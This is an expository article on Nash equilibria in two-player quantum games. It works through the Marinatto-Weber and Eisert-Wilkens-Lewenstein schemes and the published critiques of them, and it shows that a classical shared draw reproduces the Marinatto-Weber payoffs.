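# Nash equilibria in two-player quantum games: how quantum strategies create and remove them, and how existence is checked

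## Two-player games, Nash equilibrium and the quantum facts needed

Quantum game theory studies games in which the players act on quantum systems, such as the spin of an electron, instead of announcing a choice. It starts from an ordinary game with a table of payoffs. Each player receives a quantum object and acts on it, and a measurement at the end selects one cell of the table, which sets each player's payoff. The subject dates from 1999, when Meyer's *Quantum strategies* described a coin-flipping game in which a player with quantum moves always beats a player without them, and Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein's *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies* presented a quantum version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

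Much of the work since then concerns Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome. A quantum version of a game can lose an equilibrium that the original had, gain new ones, or have none unless the players randomise. This depends on the quantum state the players start from, how strongly it links their two systems, and which moves the rules allow.

### Payoff tables and equilibrium

A two-player game consists of a list of strategies for each player and, for every pair of strategies, a numerical payoff for each player. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player, so every cell of the payoff table represents a profile. The players choose simultaneously. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) distinguished his theory from the earlier study of coalitions by assuming that each player acts without collaborating or communicating with the others.

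In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two accomplices in separate rooms. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent (C) or defect by testifying (D). Landsburg (2004), in *Quantum Game Theory*, reads the payoffs as years taken off a ten-year sentence, with player 1's payoff written first:

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

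A best response is a strategy that earns a player at least as much as any other strategy would, given what the opponent does. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which both strategies are best responses to each other. If P₁ and P₂ are the payoffs, the profile (s*, t*) is an equilibrium when

P₁(s*, t*) ≥ P₁(s, t*) for every s, and P₂(s*, t*) ≥ P₂(s*, t) for every t.

The equilibrium is strict if any player who alone changes strategy ends up worse off, so that "≥" becomes ">". Writers sometimes fail to distinguish strict equilibria from ordinary ones. *Quantum games*, a review of the field by Khan, Solmeyer and colleagues (2018), describes a deviation from equilibrium in words as leading to a less preferred outcome, which is the strict version, but its formal condition allows ties.

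Finding the equilibria of a small table takes one check per cell:

- At (C, C), player 1 can switch to D and earn 5 instead of 3. Not an equilibrium.
- At (C, D), player 1 can switch to D and earn 1 instead of 0. Not an equilibrium.
- At (D, C), player 2 can switch to D and earn 1 instead of 0. Not an equilibrium.
- At (D, D), either player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. This is an equilibrium, and a strict one.

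Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning single definite moves. Letting the players randomise adds no others. If the other player cooperates with probability q, defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q on average and cooperating earns 3q, so defecting earns 1 + q more whatever q is. In game theory terms, D strictly dominates C, and no equilibrium can involve a strictly dominated strategy.

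The game is a dilemma because both players would prefer (C, C) to (D, D). A profile is Pareto optimal if no other profile makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Landsburg observes that (D, D) is the only cell that is not Pareto optimal. Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein wrote that only mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal in the classical game, but this is a slip, because player 2 earns 5 at (C, D) and less in every other cell. Both (C, D) and (D, C) are therefore Pareto optimal too, even though one player earns nothing in each.

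### Games with no pure equilibrium

Some games have no stable cell at all. In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell somebody has just lost and would have won by showing the other side. No pure equilibrium exists.

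People who play this game randomise. A mixed strategy is a random choice among pure strategies with stated probabilities, and a player's expected payoff is the average over the cells, weighted by their probabilities. If player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1 expects (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and player 2 expects the negative of that. Whenever q differs from ½, player 1 does best with a pure strategy, which player 2 can then exploit. The only Nash equilibrium is p = q = ½, where both players expect zero. Every strategy earns an expected payoff of zero against an opponent who mixes evenly, so neither player gains by deviating, but the equilibrium is not strict.

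Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may mix, as in matching pennies. His improved proof of 1951 defines an adjustment to any pair of mixed strategies. It increases the probability of each pure strategy by the amount that strategy would earn above the player's current mix, or by zero if it would earn less, then rescales each player's probabilities to sum to one. The adjustment is a continuous map from the set of mixed-strategy pairs to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one pair unchanged.

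At that fixed point all the gains are zero. At least one of the pure strategies a player uses earns no more than the player's mix, so its gain is zero. If any of that player's other gains were positive, the rescaling would lower this strategy's probability, and the point would not be fixed. Neither player can therefore gain by switching strategies, so the pair is an equilibrium.

Nash's theorem applies to games in which each player has finitely many moves. A player's possible quantum moves form a continuum, so the theorem does not directly cover a game that allows all of them, and the existence of an equilibrium needs a separate proof.

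### Qubits, amplitudes and moves

A classical coin lies heads up or tails up. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, also has two states that a measurement can tell apart, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, but in general its state is a superposition

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1.

The complex numbers a and b are amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and it destroys the superposition. For instance, a qubit in the state 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8i|1⟩ gives 0 with probability 0.36 and 1 with probability 0.64. Multiplying both amplitudes by the same complex number of magnitude 1 (a phase) has no observable effect.

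Before the measurement, a player can apply a unitary move, a reversible operation that acts linearly on the amplitudes and keeps the total probability at 1. The simplest are doing nothing, I, and flipping, σx, which swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. Ferraris and Umanità (2026), in *Quantum game theory for 2×2 games*, write every such move, up to an irrelevant phase, as

U = wI + ixσx + iyσy + izσz, with w, x, y, z real and w² + x² + y² + z² = 1.

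The full set is called SU(2), and its four building blocks serve as the basic moves. I stands for cooperating (C), and iσx, the flip with a harmless factor i, stands for defecting (D). The move iσz, called Q, multiplies |0⟩ by i and |1⟩ by −i, while iσy turns |0⟩ into −|1⟩ and |1⟩ into |0⟩. If someone applies a move to a single qubit in state |0⟩ and measures it straight away, Q gives the same result as doing nothing, and iσy gives the same result as a flip. The signs and factors of i affect the result only if amplitudes later add together.

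### Superposing is not randomising

Amplitudes can cancel when they add. The Hadamard move H, a standard operation in quantum computing, sends |0⟩ to (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ to (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. If a qubit starts in |0⟩ and is measured after one H, each result has probability ½. If H is applied a second time before measuring, two routes lead to each result, and their amplitudes add. The total is ½ + ½ = 1 for |0⟩ and ½ − ½ = 0 for |1⟩, so the qubit returns to |0⟩ with certainty.

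Randomising cannot do this. Turning over a real penny with probability ½ makes it show heads half the time. Turning it over again with any probability r leaves the chance of heads at ½(1 − r) + ½r = ½. Because probabilities are never negative, those of two routes to the same result add and cannot cancel.

Meyer turned the difference into a game related to matching pennies. A penny starts heads up in a box. The quantum player acts on it, the opponent secretly flips it or leaves it, and the quantum player acts again, winning if it ends heads up. If both players can only flip the penny or leave it, the game has no pure equilibrium, and each player wins half the time under optimal mixing. If the quantum player uses H for both moves, they win every time. The first H puts the penny into the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. A flip swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩, which leaves this state unchanged, so the opponent's choice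 has no effect and the second H restores heads.

In Meyer's game, the quantum player moves twice. When each player moves only once, superposing two moves can give the same outcome probabilities as choosing between them at random. Ferraris and Umanità show that if a qubit's starting amplitudes are real, the move cos(θ/2) I + i sin(θ/2) σx gives the same outcome probabilities as leaving the qubit alone with probability cos²(θ/2) and flipping it otherwise. This can fail if the amplitudes are not all real. If the qubit starts in (|0⟩ + i|1⟩)/√2 and θ is 90 degrees, the two contributions to |0⟩ cancel and the measurement never gives 0, whereas the random flip would give 0 half the time.

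Even so, a weighted coin can match any odds that a single measured qubit can produce. Landsburg (2011), in an encyclopedia article also titled *Quantum Game Theory*, concludes that one quantum penny is exactly as useful as a classical randomising device. In a game where each player moves once, the players need two qubits in a joint state to achieve anything new.

### Four profiles, four basis states

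Give each player a qubit and let |0⟩ stand for C and |1⟩ for D. A measurement of the pair then has four possible results, |CC⟩, |CD⟩, |DC⟩ and |DD⟩, one for each cell of the payoff table. The general state of the pair is a superposition of the four profiles:

a|CC⟩ + b|CD⟩ + c|DC⟩ + d|DD⟩, with |a|² + |b|² + |c|² + |d|² = 1.

The probability of each cell is the squared magnitude of its amplitude, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma player 1's expected payoff is 3|a|² + 5|c|² + |d|² and player 2's is 3|a|² + 5|b|² + |d|². The state (|CC⟩ + |DD⟩)/√2 gives each player an expected payoff of 2.

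If each qubit has its own state, the joint amplitudes are products of the separate ones, so ad = bc. A state that breaks this rule is entangled, meaning that neither qubit has a definite state apart from the other. The state (|CC⟩ + |DD⟩)/√2 is entangled because ad = ½ and bc = 0. Measuring it gives CC or DD with probability ½ each, which two players mixing independently cannot achieve. If they cooperate with probabilities p and q, they never produce CD or DC only when p(1 − q) = 0 and (1 − p)q = 0, so either both always cooperate or both always defect.

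A shared coin toss could also produce a fifty-fifty split between CC and DD, but it could not reproduce how the entangled pair responds to later moves. Landsburg lets the players rotate their qubits by angles θ and φ before measurement, which gives CC and DD with probability ½cos²(θ − φ) each, and CD and DC with probability ½sin²(θ − φ) each. Suppose both players rotate by 45 degrees. If a coin toss had already settled the pair on CC or DD, these rotations would randomize each qubit separately, and all four outcomes would be equally likely. From the entangled state, the qubits still always match because the two contributions to each mismatched outcome cancel. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, each player expects 2 + ½sin²(θ − φ), so one player's rotation changes both players' expected payoffs, even though each qubit taken alone still shows C and D equally often.

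### What it means to create or remove an equilibrium

A quantum extension keeps the classical payoffs for the measured outcomes but gives the players new moves, and often a new starting state, so it is a new game. Allowing players to randomise in a classical game also creates a new game. Bleiler (2008), in *A Formalism for Quantum Games and an Application*, points out that a "mixed equilibrium" of matching pennies is actually an equilibrium of a larger game whose strategies are probabilities, and blames much of the confusion about quantum games on this loose usage. Bleiler calls a quantum extension proper if restricting the players to certain quantum moves gives back the original game. Khan and Phoenix (2011), in *Nash equilibrium in quantum superpositions*, argue that it makes sense to call equilibria "new" in such extensions, because the larger game contains the original one.

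In a proper extension, a removed equilibrium is still available as a profile with its old payoffs, but one of the players can now earn more by switching to a new move. A created equilibrium is one that the larger game has and the old game lacked. It must use at least one new move, because if a profile of old moves was not an equilibrium in the old game, some player could gain by deviating from it, and that deviation is still available.

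Letting players randomise over their old moves can create equilibria in this sense but never removes a pure one, because a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of what its pure strategies earn and so cannot beat the best of them. Adding quantum moves can remove a pure equilibrium. Eisert and colleagues found that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with maximal entanglement and a restricted set of quantum moves, mutual defection stops being an equilibrium and a different one appears.

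Some quantum extensions are not proper. The scheme introduced in *A Quantum Approach To Static Games Of Complete Information* (Marinatto and Weber, 2000) does not undo the entanglement before measurement, so, as Khan and colleagues note, it does not reduce to the original game. When the qubits start entangled, leaving a qubit alone and flipping it no longer give the payoffs that C and D gave in the original game. The two games then have different payoff tables, and a pair of moves can become an equilibrium even though neither player has gained a new move.

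Researchers disagree about whether an equilibrium of the quantum game shows how to play the classical one. Van Enk and Pike (2002), in *Classical Rules in Quantum Games*, argue that it does not, because games are defined by their rules and the quantum Prisoner's Dilemma has different rules. *When quantum games can be played classically* (2018) defends the same position. Landsburg (2004) argues the opposite on practical grounds. A referee who receives the message "I defect" cannot tell whether the player tossed a coin first, or whether the message was in a superposition until it was read, and a model should allow what nobody can forbid. That is a good argument for enlarging the list of moves, but it does not justify the entangled pair, which somebody has to prepare and hand out. Landsburg grants that if the two qubits start out unentangled, the construction gives back only the classical game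 with mixed strategies. Van Enk and Pike object to supplying the entangled pair, since an interrogator who does so is helping the prisoners.

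## What the amplitudes of the shared starting state do to the equilibria

In the Marinatto-Weber scheme, each player holds one qubit and can only leave it alone or flip it. Neither player gains a new move, so any difference between the quantum game and the classical one comes from the qubits' shared starting state.

### The scheme step by step

1. A referee prepares two qubits in a state a|CC⟩ + b|CD⟩ + c|DC⟩ + d|DD⟩, which both players know, and gives one qubit to each player.
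2. Without communicating, each player leaves their qubit alone (the move I) or flips it (σx). They may randomise: player 1 leaves it alone with probability p and player 2 with probability q.
3. The referee measures both qubits and pays the players whatever the classical table lists for the resulting cell.

Marinatto and Weber call the joint state the players' "strategy" and the operations on it their "tactics". In ordinary game theory a strategy is something a player chooses, so in this report the strategies are leaving and flipping, and the starting state is part of the rules.

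If the qubits start in |CC⟩, a player who leaves their qubit alone cooperates and a player who flips it defects, so the game is the classical one.

### The effective payoff table

The probabilities, or weights, of CC, CD, DC and DD in the starting state are w₁ = |a|², w₂ = |b|², w₃ = |c|² and w₄ = |d|². A flip by player 2 swaps |CC⟩ with |CD⟩ and |DC⟩ with |DD⟩. A flip by player 1 swaps |CC⟩ with |DC⟩ and |CD⟩ with |DD⟩. Each amplitude therefore moves as a whole to another cell, and no two amplitudes land on the same one.

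The expected payoffs follow directly. In this table, CC stands for the pair of payoffs in the classical cell (C, C), and so on:

| | Player 2 leaves | Player 2 flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 leaves** | w₁CC + w₂CD + w₃DC + w₄DD | w₁CD + w₂CC + w₃DD + w₄DC |
| **Player 1 flips** | w₁DC + w₂DD + w₃CC + w₄CD | w₁DD + w₂DC + w₃CD + w₄CC |

The terms with w₁ form the original table, those with w₂ form the table with its columns swapped, those with w₃ form the table with its rows swapped, and those with w₄ form the table with both swapped. The effective game is the average of these four tables, weighted by the squared amplitudes. *On Correlated Equilibria in Marinatto–Weber Type Quantum Games* (Frąckiewicz, 2020) interprets it as a lottery over four classical games, in which the players must move without knowing which game was drawn.

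The result is again a two-by-two table, so by Nash's theorem the game has at least one equilibrium for every starting state, though perhaps only a mixed one.

### The test for a strict equilibrium

Let g₁ be the amount player 1 gains in the classical game by playing C instead of D when player 2 plays C, and let h₁ be the same gain when player 2 plays D. Player 2's corresponding gains are g₂ and h₂. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players have g = −2 and h = −1.

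Suppose player 2 leaves their qubit alone. If the pair started in |CC⟩, player 1 would earn g₁ more by leaving than by flipping. From |CD⟩ the difference would be h₁. From |DC⟩ and |DD⟩ player 1 already holds a D, so leaving means defecting, and the differences are −g₁ and −h₁. Averaging over the four weights, and doing the same for player 2, shows that both players leaving their qubits alone is a strict equilibrium exactly when

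g₁(w₁ − w₃) + h₁(w₂ − w₄) > 0 and g₂(w₁ − w₂) + h₂(w₃ − w₄) > 0.

The same test works for the other profiles once the weights are swapped. If player 1 flips in the profile, w₁ swaps with w₃ and w₂ with w₄. If player 2 flips, w₁ swaps with w₂ and w₃ with w₄.

Both inequalities are linear in the weights. The four weights are non-negative and sum to one, so they correspond to the points of a tetrahedron whose corners are the four basis states, and each inequality holds on one side of a plane. The weights for which a given profile is a strict equilibrium, if there are any, therefore form a region bounded by planes. Iqbal and Toor (2001) set this out in *Equilibria of Replicator Dynamics in Quantum Games*, in a revised text dated 3 November 2026. All the planes pass through the centre of the tetrahedron, where the four weights are equal and every profile gives the same payoffs.

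As the weights move along a straight line, each player's advantage changes at a constant rate, so it can change sign only once. One of Iqbal and Toor's examples has g₁ = 1, h₁ = 2, g₂ = 1 and h₂ = 3. Both players prefer their first move whatever the other does, so the first cell is the only equilibrium of the classical game. If the weights move in a straight line from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.36, 0.37, 0.10, 0.17), and t is the fraction of the way covered, then player 2's advantage from leaving when player 1 leaves is 1 − 1.22t. This reaches zero at t = 50/61, about 0.82. After that, player 2 does better by flipping, and the strict equilibrium moves to the profile in which player 1 leaves and player 2 flips.

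### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the referee prepares a|CC⟩ + b|DD⟩, where b is now the amplitude of DD, and let β = |b|². The weights are w₁ = 1 − β, w₄ = β and w₂ = w₃ = 0. Player 1's expected payoffs are:

| | Player 2 leaves | Player 2 flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 leaves** | 3 − 2β | 5β |
| **Player 1 flips** | 5 − 5β | 1 + 2β |

Player 2's payoffs are the same with the two players' roles exchanged. If the opponent leaves, flipping earns 2 − 3β more than leaving. If the opponent flips, it earns 1 − 3β more. The equilibria depend on the signs of these two numbers:

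- For β below 1/3 both are positive, so flipping strictly dominates. Both players flip, and each earns 1 + 2β.
- For β between 1/3 and 2/3 each player wants to do the opposite of the other. There are two pure equilibria, in each of which one player leaves and the other flips. The one who leaves earns 5β and the one who flips earns 5 − 5β.
- For β above 2/3 both are negative, so leaving strictly dominates. Both players leave, and each earns 3 − 2β.

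At the thresholds themselves the neighbouring equilibria coexist, but somebody is indifferent, so they are not strict.

At β = 0, the equilibrium in which both players flip is mutual defection. At β = 1, the qubits start in |DD⟩, so a player defects by leaving the qubit alone. The equilibrium in which both leave is therefore also mutual defection, and it again gives each player a payoff of 1. More generally, replacing β with 1 − β and swapping "leave" and "flip" reproduces the same table, so the upper third of the range has the same equilibria as the lower third, with the two moves swapped.

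In the middle third of the range of β, the players face a coordination problem. They have to settle, without communicating, who leaves their qubit unchanged and who flips it. At β = ½, each asymmetric equilibrium pays both players 2.5, compared with 1 for mutual defection and 3 for mutual cooperation in the classical game. If they fail to coordinate, each expects 2. There is also a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each player leaves their qubit unchanged with probability 3β − 1. At β = ½, it pays each player 2.25.

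Iqbal and Toor also bound how far the weights can shift before a strict equilibrium is at risk. For the classical Prisoner's Dilemma, the bound guarantees that mutual defection stays a strict equilibrium while less than a quarter of the weight has moved away from CC, regardless of which cells it moves to. The bound is conservative, since the threshold in the table above is a third when all of that weight goes to DD.

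### Matching pennies

Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so one might hope that a suitable starting state would give it one. Let w₁ to w₄ be the weights of heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. If both players leave their coins alone, player 1 expects

S = w₁ + w₄ − w₂ − w₃,

which is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch. If one player flips, player 1 expects −S, and if both flip, S again. The effective table is the original one multiplied by S, a number between −1 and 1. A positive S below 1 lowers the stakes, and a negative S exchanges the players' roles. In either case somebody still wants to switch in every cell. Pure equilibria appear only when S = 0, and then every profile pays zero, so all four are equilibria and none is strict.

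This depends on the even stakes of matching pennies. Consider a game with the same circular pattern but uneven payoffs:

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Player 1: tails** | 2, 0 | 0, 3 |

It has no pure equilibrium either. Its only equilibrium is mixed, with player 1 showing heads three quarters of the time and player 2 a third of the time. The payoff differences match those in another of Iqbal and Toor's examples, in which the starting weights are (0.50, 0.05, 0.35, 0.10). The effective table is then:

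| | Player 2 leaves | Player 2 flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 leaves** | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.70, 1.10 |
| **Player 1 flips** | 1.10, 0.50 | 0.45, 1.60 |

Player 2 now prefers to flip no matter what player 1 does, and player 1's best response is not to flip. That pair of strategies is a strict pure equilibrium, and the mixed equilibrium no longer exists.

In every two-by-two game, the factor S multiplies g − h, which is how much a player's preference between the two moves depends on the opponent's move. When S = 0, this dependence vanishes, and each player either has a dominant move or is indifferent.

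### The Battle of the Sexes

Marinatto and Weber developed their scheme on a game with too many equilibria. Alice and Bob want to spend the evening together, but Alice prefers the opera (O) and Bob prefers television (T). The payoffs only have to satisfy an ordering, and the values 5, 3 and 1 will do:

| | Bob: O | Bob: T |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: O** | 5, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice: T** | 1, 1 | 3, 5 |

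Both (O, O) and (T, T) are strict equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, Alice chooses the opera with probability 2/3 and Bob with probability 1/3. Each player's expected payoff is then only 7/3, which is lower than what either gets in their less preferred pure equilibrium.

From the starting state (|OO⟩ + |TT⟩)/√2, each player's effective payoff is 4 if both leave their qubits unchanged or both flip them, and 1 if only one player flips, so their interests no longer conflict. The mixed equilibrium, in which each player flips with probability 1/2, gives each of them only 2.5, so both discard it. The two remaining pure equilibria both end in the starting state, so Marinatto and Weber called that state the unique solution of the game.

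Benjamin (2000), in a published *Comment* on their paper, disagreed because the players choose operations, and two pairs of operations are still equally good. A player who does not know whether the other will leave or flip has no way to decide, and a mismatch brings the worst payoff in the table. Benjamin did see some improvement over the classical game, where even players who can talk have no formal way to decide who gets the larger payoff. In the quantum version, they can agree on a pair of operations after a brief conversation.

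Marinatto and Weber answered in a *Reply* published in November 2000. They argued that rational players will do nothing, since both pairs of operations lead back to the state the players already hold. Acting on the qubit would risk a mismatch with no prospect of a better payoff.

Benjamin's argument is stronger. A player who leaves while the other flips faces the same risk that Marinatto and Weber describe, and swapping the labels "leave" and "flip" does not change the effective table. The payoffs therefore give no reason to prefer leaving. Doing nothing may well stand out as the obvious choice, and real people might coordinate on it, but they would be relying on a convention that is not part of the equilibrium conditions.

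Later authors looked for a starting state that would give players a reason to choose between both leaving and both flipping. In *Dilemma and Quantum Battle of Sexes*, Nawaz and Toor (2004) used a state with weights 5/16, 5/16, 1/16 and 5/16 for OO, OT, TO and TT. With the payoffs above, each player gets 2.875 if both leave or both flip. If only one flips, that player gets 1.875 and the one who left gets 2.375. Leaving is therefore safer, and Nawaz and Toor took both leaving as the unique solution.

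Both profiles are still strict equilibria, so this solution depends on a rule for choosing between them. Frąckiewicz (2009), in *The Ultimate Solution to the Quantum Battle of the Sexes game*, agrees with Benjamin on the original state and explicitly uses risk dominance, from Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, as the rule. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

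Frąckiewicz then shows that other starting states give much higher payoffs under the same rule. With weights 0.485, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.485, the rule selects the equilibrium in which both players flip, and each gets 3.91. Payoffs can come as close to 4 as one likes but never reach it, because at 4 the two mismatches give the same payoffs and the rule no longer separates the pure equilibria. The reason for choosing one of them also weakens as the payoffs approach 4. In the 3.91 example, a player in a mismatch gets 1.10 after flipping and 1.08 after not flipping, so coordination depends on both players acting on a difference of 0.02.

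### A classical draw gives the same payoffs

A game with no quantum objects can reproduce every payoff in the Marinatto-Weber scheme. In this game, the referee draws one of the four cells at random, with probabilities w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄, and sets two ordinary pennies to match it. Each player receives one penny in a sealed box and either turns the box over or leaves it alone. The referee then opens both boxes and pays according to the classical table.

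The proof compares the final probabilities in the two games. In the penny game, each pair of pure moves carries each starting cell to a different final cell, so the probability of a final cell is the weight of the starting cell that leads to it. In the quantum game, the same moves carry the amplitudes between the same cells, so each final cell receives one amplitude, whose squared magnitude equals that weight. The two games therefore give every pair of pure moves the same outcome probabilities and payoffs. If the players randomise, both games average these payoffs with the same probabilities p and q, so they have the same best responses and equilibria.

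It follows that the phases of the amplitudes have no effect on the game, and neither does entanglement as such. Compare these two states:

½(|CC⟩ + |CD⟩ + |DC⟩ + |DD⟩) and ½(|CC⟩ + |CD⟩ + |DC⟩ − |DD⟩).

The state with the plus sign is unentangled, because it is the product of two qubits, each in the state (|C⟩ + |D⟩)/√2. The state with the minus sign is entangled, since ad = −¼ and bc = ¼. All four weights are ¼ in both states, so each player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 2.25 whatever either player does.

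In their revised text, Iqbal and Toor draw the same conclusion about their own examples. The equilibria do change, but shared randomness can produce the same changes in the payoff table, so none of them is evidence of a quantum advantage. The original paper contains a hint of this in Marinatto and Weber's remark that amplitudes do not interfere in the kind of game they were studying. Iqbal and Toor say that a specifically quantum effect would require more moves or a different measurement.

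In the classical Battle of the Sexes, (O, O) and (T, T) are both Pareto-optimal equilibria. Alice and Bob can also get the even split of 4 each without qubits, by watching a fair coin toss and both playing O on heads and T on tails. Some introductions still present the quantum scheme as achieving something new. *Quantumizing Classical Games* (2023), for example, credits the quantum version with a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, "which is not possible in the classical case".

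The quantum game should therefore be compared with a classical game that has the same shared draw, and the scheme adds nothing to that game. It does add something to a game whose players share nothing, but only by relaxing the rules. Van Enk and Pike point out that players in a non-cooperative game may not use correlated random variables, and that giving them an entangled state blurs this restriction. They were criticizing the Eisert-Wilkens-Lewenstein scheme, but their objection applies even more strongly to this one, because the shared draw accounts for its whole effect.

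In a correlated equilibrium of a classical game, a mediator draws a cell of the payoff table with known probabilities and privately tells each player their own strategy in that cell, and neither player can gain by disobeying. Frąckiewicz (2020) proved that if the squared amplitudes of the starting state form a correlated equilibrium of the classical game, then it is a Nash equilibrium of the quantum game for both players to leave their qubits unchanged.

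The converse fails, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. With four equal weights, all profiles tie, so it is an equilibrium for both players to leave their pennies unturned. But a player who was told to cooperate would defect, so the equal draw is not a correlated equilibrium. The two notions differ because a player with a mediator learns the recommended move before choosing, while the owner of a sealed penny must decide whether to turn it over without seeing it.

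In the Prisoner's Dilemma at β = ½, the players can earn 2.5 each only because neither knows whether their own qubit would give C or D. A player who could look would set it to D every time, and the result would be mutual defection. Benjamin raised the same difficulty for the Battle of the Sexes. If the rules allow every physically possible operation, a player can measure the qubit, which destroys the entanglement, and then choose whether to flip it. This raises the largest possible payoff from 4 to 5, so players have a motive to do it, and the original dilemma returns.

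### Frąckiewicz's criticism and the modified scheme

The strong influence of the starting state is a common complaint about the scheme. Frąckiewicz (2014), in *A new model for quantum game based on the Marinatto-Weber approach*, does not count it as a fault in itself, since many results in quantum information depend on a specially prepared state. In those results, however, the state has to be entangled. Here an unentangled one is enough to change the game. Starting the Battle of the Sexes from (|OO⟩ + |OT⟩)/√2 produces this table:

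| | Bob leaves | Bob flips |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice leaves** | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Alice flips** | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

Bob's qubit starts in (|O⟩ + |T⟩)/√2, which a flip does not change, so Bob cannot influence the result. Alice leaves her qubit alone, and the players get 3 and 2.

Marinatto and Weber claimed that the results do not depend on the starting state if it is unentangled, because each player can first turn their qubit into whatever state they want. This is true if the players may use every unitary move. If they can only flip their qubits or leave them unchanged, it is true for the four basis states but not for their superpositions. Frąckiewicz considers adding moves that would turn Bob's qubit back into a definite O or T, but finds this "a bit artificial".

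The players would still have no say in the starting state, even though Marinatto and Weber describe it as their joint strategy. A referee could choose a state that favours one player even in a symmetric game, and the other player could not refuse it.

Frąckiewicz's modified scheme gives each player that right. Besides choosing to leave or flip, each player declares "classical" or "quantum". If both declare "quantum", they act on the prepared state. Otherwise they act on the state that reproduces the original game, |CC⟩ or |OO⟩. Each player has four pure strategies, so the payoff table has sixteen cells. The four cells in which both declare "quantum" contain the Marinatto-Weber payoffs, and the other twelve contain classical ones. Restricting both players to "classical" gives back the original game, so the scheme is a proper extension in Bleiler's sense. The scheme also preserves every classical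 equilibrium, because a player who alone switches to "quantum" still plays the classical game.

Letting players refuse the quantum game removes some of its equilibria. In the Battle of the Sexes with (|OO⟩ + |TT⟩)/√2, if both players declare "quantum" and leave their qubits alone, each gets 4. Alice can get 5 by switching to "classical", which makes the game start from |OO⟩. If both players instead declare "quantum" and flip their qubits, Bob can get 5 at (T, T) by switching to "classical". Neither profile is an equilibrium any longer, and Frąckiewicz concludes that the players would never choose this state.

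In the original scheme, the state (|OT⟩ + |TO⟩)/√2 is equivalent to the other one, except that the players must mismatch their moves. It does better in the modified scheme, where one quantum profile is still an equilibrium: Alice leaves her qubit unchanged, Bob flips his, and each earns 4. If Alice refuses the quantum state, Bob's flip has already committed him to television, so she can get at most 3. If Bob refuses, Alice is committed to the opera, and he can get at most 3. Frąckiewicz regards this profile as the most reasonable one. However, the equilibria that pay 5 to one player and 3 to the other remain, so the players have to choose among more equilibria than before.

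In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a|CC⟩ + b|DD⟩, the same right eliminates most of the original scheme's equilibria. If player 1 declares "quantum" and leaves the qubit alone, player 2 can earn 5 by declaring "classical" and flipping. For every β above zero, this rules out both asymmetric equilibria and the one in which both players leave their qubits alone. The profile in which both declare "quantum" and flip remains an equilibrium up to β = 1/3, where it pays each player 5/3. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium and pays each player 1.

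The referee can still simulate the modified scheme classically, by drawing the hidden pennies as before and using them only if both players have declared "quantum". The prepared state does not have to be entangled either. Frąckiewicz gives an example that starts from the unentangled state in which both qubits are flipped. The game has a good equilibrium that pays each player 5 and a bad one that pays each player 2, and the players can earn 5 each by declaring "quantum" and flipping.

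Frąckiewicz later proposed another requirement, that renaming the moves of the classical game should only rename the moves of the quantum game. *Strong isomorphism in Marinatto-Weber type quantum games* (Frąckiewicz, 2017) finds that both the original two-by-two scheme and the modified version meet it. The requirement can fail when a player has more than two moves. In one example, player 1 has two moves and player 2 has three, and a larger quantum system with one basis state per cell replaces the qubits. Frąckiewicz tests two published ways of choosing player 2's three operations. Under both, one version of the game has no pure equilibrium, but the same game has two pure equilibria when two of player 2's moves are renamed.

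## How a limited set of quantum moves gives the Prisoner's Dilemma a new equilibrium

The Eisert-Wilkens-Lewenstein (EWL) scheme always begins with |CC⟩ and gives the players new moves, whereas the Marinatto-Weber scheme changes the shared starting state and keeps the moves classical. EWL also undoes the entanglement before the measurement, so players who use only C and D play the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one extra move is enough to replace mutual defection with an equilibrium in which each player's payoff is 3.

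### The scheme step by step

1. A referee prepares two qubits in the state |CC⟩.
2. The referee entangles them with the operation J = exp(iγ σx⊗σx/2), which turns |CC⟩ into cos(γ/2)|CC⟩ + i sin(γ/2)|DD⟩.
3. Each player receives one qubit and applies a unitary move from a permitted list.
4. The referee takes both qubits back and applies J†, the inverse of J.
5. The referee measures each qubit as C or D.
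6. The players receive the payoffs in the matching cell of the classical table.

Both players know the angle γ, which runs from 0 to 90 degrees. The entanglement level s = sin²γ is 0 when J does nothing and 1 when it produces the maximally entangled state (|CC⟩ + i|DD⟩)/√2.

### Why classical moves give the classical game

Two operations commute if applying them in either order has the same effect. J is a combination of the identity and σx⊗σx, and the classical moves are C = I and D = iσx. Since σx commutes with itself, J commutes with every pair of classical moves. Applying J before the players move therefore has the same effect as applying it afterwards, where J† would cancel it. The qubits end up as if they had never been entangled, and each pair of classical moves leads with certainty to its own cell of the table, whatever the value of γ.

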